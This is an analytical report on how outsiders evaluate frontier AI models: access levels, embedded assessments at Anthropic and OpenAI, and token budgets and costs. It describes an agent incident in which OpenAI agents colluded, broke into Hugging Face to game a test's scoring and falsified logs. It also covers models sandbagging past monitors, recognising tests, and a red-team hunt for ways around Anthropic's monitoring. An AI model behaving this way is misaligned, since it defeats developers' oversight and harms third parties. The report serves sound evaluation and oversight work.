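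Evaluators who test models through the public interface are limited in what they can learn. A released model may score low on a dangerous task only because it refuses to do it. Evaluators also can't test models that developers use only internally. Developers may have trained a model on a well-known benchmark, by accident or on purpose, which raises its score without improving its ability.

Brundage and colleagues list more mundane problems: strict limits on how many requests an evaluator can send, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that invalidate results halfway through. When demand is high, some providers switch to a weaker version of the model without telling anyone, so an evaluator using a public interface may not know which model produced the score.

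With an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, an evaluator can download the weights, keep an unchanged copy and train away the model's refusals. But doing that for every release would take much more work than adding each model to a leaderboard. More benchmark runs would make a leaderboard's scores more precise, but they wouldn't measure what a closed model can do with its safeguards off.

### Scale AI's work with the US government

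Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments, announced an agreement in February 2025 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. They would develop tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. A developer could have a model tested once and choose whether to share the results with government institutes around the world. Scale argued that this would save governments from building their own costly testing operations. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but a contractor can run standard tests on many models. Because the scheme is voluntary, the least careful developers may stay away.

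The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, came out 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

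DualChem covered thirty models, about as many as UK AISI tested in its first two years, but it is a single set of questions about a single risk. If each model answered every question once, there were about 18,000 answers. METR's 1,000 runs on one model are far fewer, but each is an attempt at a multi-step task that may take a human expert hours. Scale also wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model. Accuracy on questions can only hint at this, and measuring it directly requires an uplift study.

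### What developers test themselves

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives an idea of how much testing developers do in-house. It has 70 pages on training, behaviour and resistance to attack before the chapter on dangerous capabilities. The tests include jailbreaks, health advice, invented facts, deception in coding and whether the model obeys restrictions. Outsiders could not have run some of them. For example, OpenAI checked during training for signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, and used records of its internal work with Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehaviour.

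UK AISI's and Apollo's results take up about four of the roughly 50 pages on alignment and monitoring. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but these suggest that much of the published evidence on these questions comes from the developer.

Developers have also run unusual tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out several he had not seen before. In one, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. The results were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. In another, the model had to carry out simulated laboratory work, including changing the DNA of three harmless organisms.

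Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. That is about 140 times as many as METR uses to measure one model's time horizon, although Anthropic's runs involved several models and may have been much shorter. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems because of a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access in the test environment. It carried out the review only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in late July, so the earliest incident, from April, went unnoticed for months.

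Developers also decide what their results mean. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assesses the model's alignment risk partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which the company considers at least as capable overall and had already judged to pose very low risk. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any error about Fable 5 may well carry over to Opus 5.

Few companies have committed to strong internal checks on such judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the written safety policies of 12 developers. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that hasn't said how much risk is too much can justify a release after almost any test result. These scores measure written commitments, and some companies may do more than they promise. Developers sometimes reach unwelcome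 conclusions about their own products. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, and UK AISI's tests supported that judgement. Without those tests, outsiders would have had much less reason to trust the rating.

The private record looks like this on the four measures of scale:

| Tester | Coverage | Depth | Breadth | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 11 model reports in 2025–26; time horizons for about 20 models | About 1,000 runs per time horizon; sometimes railfree versions and raw reasoning | Autonomy, AI research, risks from agents inside companies | Around some releases, plus two rounds of company-level work in 2026 |
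| Apollo Research | At least 14 assessments in 2025–26, mostly of OpenAI models | From no formal assessment to 26 tests | Scheming and related behaviour | Around releases |
| SecureBio | At least three OpenAI models in 2026 | Railfree versions; 18 days from access to final report on GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology | Before release, with a retest after a fix |
| Irregular | Public results for at least two OpenAI models; also works with Anthropic | Simulated attacks and real exploitation tasks | Cyberattack | Around releases |
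| Transluce | No widely known series of model reports | White-box methods, where it has access | Varies | Unclear |
| Public leaderboards | Very wide, including Chinese models | Standard tests of public versions | General ability, little on danger | Usually soon after release |
| Scale AI | Roughly 30 models on DualChem | 600 questions | Chemistry | One benchmark so far |
| Developers | Their own models, including unreleased ones | The fullest access and the most runs | The widest | During training, before release and in internal use |

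### How outside assessment changed in 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation in outside assessments was voluntary and a few developers accounted for most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Participation has widened a little since then. Meta let Apollo test Muse Spark, and Meta and Google joined METR's pilot study. METR has also worked with Amazon. But OpenAI and Anthropic still account for 12 of the 13 assessments on Apollo's list and all eight of METR's joint model reports.

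The survey also found that public reporting was sparse and uneven. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods, and Google DeepMind usually did not name its testers. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is much better, giving the dates of access, the versions tested and what OpenAI changed. Other reports still have large gaps. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its autumn assessment.

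Evaluators have started to agree on common standards. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum: METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI, Princeton's leaderboard team, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. The Forum has issued a first statement. Shared standards should make reports easier to compare, but developers can still refuse testing.

In their survey, Brundage and colleagues said they knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. They pointed to legal barriers, including China's restrictions on sending data abroad and American limits on Chinese access to AI technology. Every founding member of the Forum is in the United States or Britain. Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions outside auditing, but it is unclear whether an audit would use non-public information.

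There was little sign of change by late 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after its public release, though before its weights came out. METR's last listed report on Chinese models dates from June 2025, and the last Chinese model it added to its time horizons before the summer of 2026 was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so lack of permission can't fully explain why METR has tested so few. One practical obstacle is that METR needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of its private tasks. METR's limited capacity may matter more, since measuring a Chinese model takes a week or two that it could have spent on an American one.

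## Access to models and to the companies that build them

What an evaluator can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives to the model and to the company itself. Most outside evaluators can query the model for a few weeks. OpenAI, for example, has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026 a few evaluators also began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could examine how the companies use and monitor their own models.

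### Four kinds of access

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard cyberattack tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether it could solve more.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model text and reads its replies. This can prove that a model has an ability, such as carrying out an attack, but not that it lacks one. When a model fails a task, the task may have been too hard, or the model may have refused it, run out of budget or failed on purpose. Testing a version without safeguards removes most refusals but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

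Grey-box access also shows evaluators some of what happens between the request and the answer, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. On a broad definition, it includes the model's raw reasoning, which may show that the model misunderstood a task or decided to underperform. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a METR finding that automated monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read a model's reasoning, and 52% when they couldn't. But the reasoning can mislead. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without alerting even monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

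White-box access means access to the model's weights and to the values that pass through its network when it runs. If a model scores 20% on a test of a dangerous capability, the evaluator can train it on similar tasks and see whether its score rises to, say, 60%, which would mean the first score was a poor guide to the danger. The evaluator can also search inside the network for signs that the model recognises a test. Methods for doing this are still immature, so finding no such signs is only weak evidence that the model doesn't recognise it. Studying the network also won't reveal which passwords the company has given the model.

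Evaluators need outside-the-box access, which covers everything around the model: training data, internal test results, monitoring systems, incident logs and staff. They might discover that the company's own engineers get 60% on the same tasks with better tools, or that nobody monitors the agents that run on the model. Evaluators can't measure the model's ability directly this way, and the company controls how complete the documents and interviews are.

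An evaluator can have more of one kind of access without having more of another. For example, an evaluator has full white-box access to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 but no access to the company that made it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough: some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release; many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model; and models increasingly recognise tests. Test recognition can develop during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of its training. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell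 when this behaviour began or what caused it.

Pre-release tests miss models that a company never intends to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names one such model, an internal research prototype, as the main model behind the break-in by the company's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Practical limits

Evaluators usually have little time with a model. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. In 2025 it said it had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, but expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. Short evaluations therefore tend to underestimate what models can do. Small faults also matter more when time is short, since one that takes two days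 to fix uses up a fifth of a ten-day window.

Rate limits further reduce how much testing an evaluator can do in the time available. A developer can easily lift them, as OpenAI did for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

Developers also change models during a test. Sometimes prompting such a change is the purpose of testing, as when OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio had found too willing to help. But an evaluator who receives a new version halfway through has to start again or publish results for an old version that nobody will use.

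All of these limits depend on the developer's goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time or a worse version of the model next time, or not invite it back. METR has been unusually open about this pressure. In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Other evaluators presumably face the same pressure, even if they don't mention it.

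### The AI Assurance Levels

Two evaluators with very different access can both report that they found no serious problem. To help readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit justifies.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. This is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and judge risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues consider this a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

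Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor has to establish that the logs are complete, that the model under test is the one the company actually uses, and that no other powerful model is running hidden from the audit. Each of these requires proving that something doesn't exist, and auditors would have to do it without taking the company's secrets. They would also need a lasting presence and very wide access. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research into making such audits possible, and the leading developers to host early trials.

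### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. The first at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. He looked for ways a misaligned agent, one with goals its developer did not intend, could do harm unnoticed. METR (2026) says Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems and made staff available throughout.

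Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one within a day and had fixed others by the time METR announced the exercise. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. He wrote that many of the weaknesses were easy to guess, but that many others were hard to find without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is good evidence that a remote tester would have missed some of them.

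Part of the reassurance came from the models' limits. Rein put together 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked models to tell which were which. The best model was right 59% of the time, little better than guessing. A human specialist got about 90% on a sample of 12. Rein also said that much of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the monitoring worked. Both protections weaken as models become more capable and learn more about the company they work in, so his conclusion may have gone out of date quickly.

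In this exercise, one person examined only part of the system. METR's account doesn't say whether he checked that Anthropic's staff review alerts in time to prevent harm. There was no set procedure in case Anthropic declined to fix something. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

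### Six days at OpenAI

In its next embedded assessment, METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, went to OpenAI's offices to work out how the agents had behaved and why. The visit was meant to last two days at the end of July. The investigators raised questions about the data in their drafts and noted gaps in it, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, and gave them more data.

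The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. Without the raw reasoning, the investigators could have described the agents' actions but would have had to guess at their motives.

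OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators therefore explained the attack without judging whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent another. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there was far too much material for three people.

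OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a description of its scope and terms. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The report was fairly open by industry standards. Fortune (2026) put it at 91 pages, compared with 37 for the report OpenAI published the same day, which METR had not seen or checked.

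The investigation also shows that AAL-4 is far off. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had tampered with some of what remained. If a cooperative company can't produce a full and accurate record of one week, an auditor has little chance of proving that another company has hidden nothing.

### The chief executives' promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly pledged employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

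Evaluators welcomed the pledges, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. As announced, the arrangement is close to what Amodei promised. How well it works for the public will depend on redactions, and Anthropic's heavy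 redactions in METR's autumn assessment were not an encouraging start.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The table draws on their own announcements and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
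| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of monitoring may follow |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

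These organisations are capable and their subjects are serious, but their access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can use a handful of models and read selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

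The limits on publishing may matter more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A model of this kind did the most to cause the Hugging Face incident, which led to the pledges. OpenAI's board safety committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but the public will have to trust the committee. Apollo's team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

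OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to what Altman promised, and gives OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to. The credit seems fair, but so far Anthropic has kept its promise better than OpenAI has.

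### What worries developers

An evaluator working inside a company could expose its trade secrets. They may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment, and could later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies that other industries already use. Evaluators can work on company laptops in separate rooms, with their activity logged and their access limited to what they need, and the company can check any material they take away. Contracts can bar them from joining a rival for a time, much as certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a contract may pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival at once.

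Working on site can be safer than working remotely with the same depth of access, because a remote evaluator with access to a model's internals needs credentials that an attacker could steal over the internet.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Evaluators may find evidence that a company's public assurances were wrong, and a court could then demand their notes. An American court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, a chance for the company to correct factual errors, and a requirement that evaluators warn it of any legal demand for their records. They concede that developers will have to accept much of the remaining risk, because an assessment that can't uncover anything embarrassing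 gives no assurance.

They also raise the possibility of an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication. This would make it easier to recruit companies, but most of the published reports would then be favourable, and readers would learn little from them. Delaying publication is easier to defend. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security weakness, provided the delay has an end date.

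The demand on the company's staff time is probably the smallest of the three burdens. Engineers have to set up accounts, lawyers have to negotiate terms, and someone has to answer questions. Much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a single liaison officer would reduce it. An assessment can also supply evidence for risk reports that the company has to write anyway. Charnock and colleagues expect the relative burden to be heavier for evaluators, because so few organisations are qualified to do this work.

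Each restriction that protects the company also limits what evaluators can discover by accident, and unexpected discoveries are one of the main reasons for placing them inside the company. Von Arx thinks outsiders find their blind spots by talking to employees. A list of approved employees protects secrets but lets the company choose who can tell evaluators what they are missing.

### Access to every frontier developer

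A body that wanted to evaluate every frontier developer would first need to know which models exist, including those that companies use only internally. For each model, it would need a version with safeguards turned off, access to the raw reasoning, high rate limits, and a copy that stays unchanged until testing ends. It would also need to fine-tune the most capable models and examine versions of them saved during training.

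Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators working inside the companies get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. They want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of models. A developer that refused a request would have to explain why. Evaluators would have the final say over their reports, publish at least quarterly and be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the board. Because internal systems change quickly, Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should be there continuously, as resident inspectors are at American nuclear plants.

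No institution has comparable access across the industry. The public doesn't know how much internal access CAISI's agreements with the companies give it. Without laws that compel access, an evaluator has no recourse if a company refuses.

An AI evaluator could begin by placing resident teams only at the few companies with the strongest internal models, much as American bank regulators keep a continuous presence only at the largest banks. For the others, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* offers a cheaper approach. The four companies it covered shared their internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI, and METR could publish without their approval. METR had to accept many of the answers without verifying them. A resident team could check a sample of such answers against what actually happens.

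Chinese developers are the hardest to include. An American or British evaluator is unlikely to be able to place staff at DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it would not see their internal models or how the companies control them.

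## How much computing a thorough test needs

An evaluator with good access to a model still has to decide how long to let it work on each task. A model attacking a simulated network runs a command, reads the result, plans its next step and often recovers from mistakes, all of which uses tokens. If it reaches the token limit before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure, and the score doesn't show whether the model was stuck or a few steps from success.

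UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots the share of tasks a model has solved against the tokens it has used. Suppose a model has solved 30% of the tasks by 1 million tokens, 40% by 10 million and 50% by 100 million, when the test ends. It would probably solve more with a billion tokens, so 50% is a lower bound on its ability. If it had instead stayed at 40% after 10 million, extra tokens would probably not have helped much, though better tools or prompts might have.

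Readers often can't tell which case they are looking at. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 sources that report scores on well-known benchmarks, including developers' system cards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### What larger budgets revealed

UK AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets than usual. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported the results in March 2026. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used "compaction", which replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that the model can keep working after its context window fills. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did.

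The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Later gains therefore take more tokens than earlier ones. If a doubling adds five points, an evaluator at 10 million tokens needs another 10 million to gain five points, then another 20 million to gain five more.

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI analysed a fuller set of these cyber runs, in which ten models made five attempts at each of 71 tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The evaluators told each model when it had completed a task, which is fairly realistic for cyberattacks because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

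The same researchers ran six models on five benchmarks in other fields, raising the budget from the level that published tests typically use. The gains varied widely:

| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
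| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Budgets matter on the two software benchmarks even though the gains there were small. Typical budgets for these tests can already be large, and UK AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. HealthBench's typical budget is tiny, yet a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. For example, a model can run an exploit to see if it works, but it can't find out whether a physician would approve of its advice.

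Separate attempts helped even on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget between ten attempts and counted only the best one, models reached a set score in 78% of conversations, up from 50%. To get this benefit in real use, somebody would have to recognise the best answer.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised scores on a set of cyberattack tasks but did not meaningfully improve them on a cyber defence benchmark. An evaluator therefore needs to check the effect of budget separately for each risk. McFadyen and colleagues did not test whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, so it is unclear whether small budgets are enough to test for that.

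### How the budget changes a time horizon

The budget also affects a model's 80% time horizon, the task length in human expert time at which it succeeds 80% of the time. (The model itself may finish much faster.) To estimate the horizon, evaluators fit a logistic curve to the model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the human time, a reflects the model's overall ability, and b reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which a − b ln t equals zero. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same expression equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

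A time horizon averages over tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

UK AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon of the best models on its narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend in horizon among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one.

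To compare budgets, UK AISI counts a success at a given budget only if the model achieved it within that budget. One long run can therefore provide results for many smaller budgets, but this assumes the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not settled how agents respond to a budget or to knowing about it.

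The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it probably extrapolates beyond any task the models attempted. In May 2026, the longest task in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite took an expert 12 hours. METR similarly warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

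UK AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running trend even though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a government deciding how to prepare for a particular model needs the high-budget result.

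### From human hours to tokens

Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI compared the human time for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human hours)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

The constant k is the number of tokens needed for a one-hour task, which UK AISI puts in the millions. If k is 2 million, a 20-hour task would need about 16 million tokens when b is 0.7 (20^0.7 is about 8) and 40 million when b is 1. The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The formula's estimates are reasonable here, but a different k would raise or lower them.

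The formula is less dependable for longer work. For a 40-hour week, the same assumptions give 26 million to 80 million tokens, whereas UK AISI's rule of thumb for a week's work is billions. An evaluator planning a week-long task could therefore be wrong about the budget by a factor of more than ten. The formula also describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so a fair test would need a larger budget than it gives. The data also exclude tasks that no model solved.

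If horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the hardest tasks models can do will become nearly six times as long in a year. By the power law, the tokens needed to test models on them would grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6. Falling prices will offset some of this growth. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly over time. But cheaper tokens also help attackers, so a criminal group may soon be able to afford a number of tokens that only a government can afford this year.

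### What a year of testing would cost

UK AISI reported that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The basic cost of testing a model is the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the cost per attempt. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, testing one model takes 355 attempts, which cost about $3,550 at the $10 average.

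Suppose 30 frontier models come out in a year. This is more than the 20 assumed earlier for staff time, because McFadyen and colleagues' study alone covered 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released within about a year. If the evaluator tests each model once for each of five risks, with as many tasks and attempts as in the cyber tests and at the same cost per run, it would need 150 sets of tests, or 53,250 runs, costing about $530,000. Even if every run cost the maximum of $60, the total would be about $3.2 million.

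A billion tokens is 20 times 50 million. If the cost rises in proportion, the average run would cost $200 and the most expensive $1,200. An evaluator would probably use fewer tasks at this length, so the table includes a smaller design with the same number of runs as the MirrorCode leaderboard, for which Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each. MirrorCode is a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code.

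| Design | Runs per model and risk | Cost per run | One model, one risk | 30 models, five risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens, 71 tasks × 5 attempts | 355 | $10 | $3,550 | $530,000 |
| 1 billion tokens, 71 tasks × 5 attempts | 355 | $200 to $1,200 | $71,000 to $426,000 | $11 million to $64 million |
| 1 billion tokens, 30 tasks × 3 attempts | 90 | $200 to $1,200 | $18,000 to $108,000 | $2.7 million to $16 million |

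The cost per run is the weakest assumption. UK AISI's average includes runs that ended early, so a run that used all 50 million tokens may have cost well over $10. Tokens also differ in price. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what coding agents can build on a limited budget, counts a token of output as two tokens of new input, and a token of stored input that the model rereads as a tenth of one. Agents constantly reread their own records, which probably explains why 50 million tokens can cost so little.

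Models also differ in how many tokens they use. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 35 million. One model's use can also vary widely between attempts at the same task. ZenML (2026) reports that on SWE Marathon, a set of large programming projects, the average attempt took 31 million tokens and the longest took 877 million. A few very long runs could make up much of an evaluator's bill.

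Actual costs for long tasks suggest that the estimates are roughly the right size. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program for $251, a task that Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. One run on a larger program cost $2,600, more than twice the highest cost per run in the table.

The example leaves out the costs of staff, test development, the computers that host the simulated networks, and repeat tests when a developer changes a model. It also assumes that evaluators could test all five risks in the same way. A set of biology questions would need far fewer tokens, while most of the cost of an uplift study is for people. For cyber tests at 50 million tokens, though, the cost of computing is low enough to be a poor reason for a small token budget. At a billion tokens, testing every model for every risk could cost tens of millions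 of dollars a year.

An evaluator may run out of time before running out of money. The $2,600 run took 19 days, longer than the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator can run many attempts at once if the developer's rate limits allow it, but each attempt still takes just as long.

### Britain's public computing

UK AISI can also use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. According to the website AI Tech Connect, UK AISI ran its tests for most of its first two years through developers' interfaces and on its own fairly small cluster. It has since used Isambard-AI for experiments on whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company might secretly damage safety work.

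AI Tech Connect considers using a public machine important for independence. That is true for open-weight models, which UK AISI could run, fine-tune and study there without anyone's permission. But a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra normally runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. Unless the developer hands over the weights, a public supercomputer can host the simulated network that the model attacks, but not the model itself.

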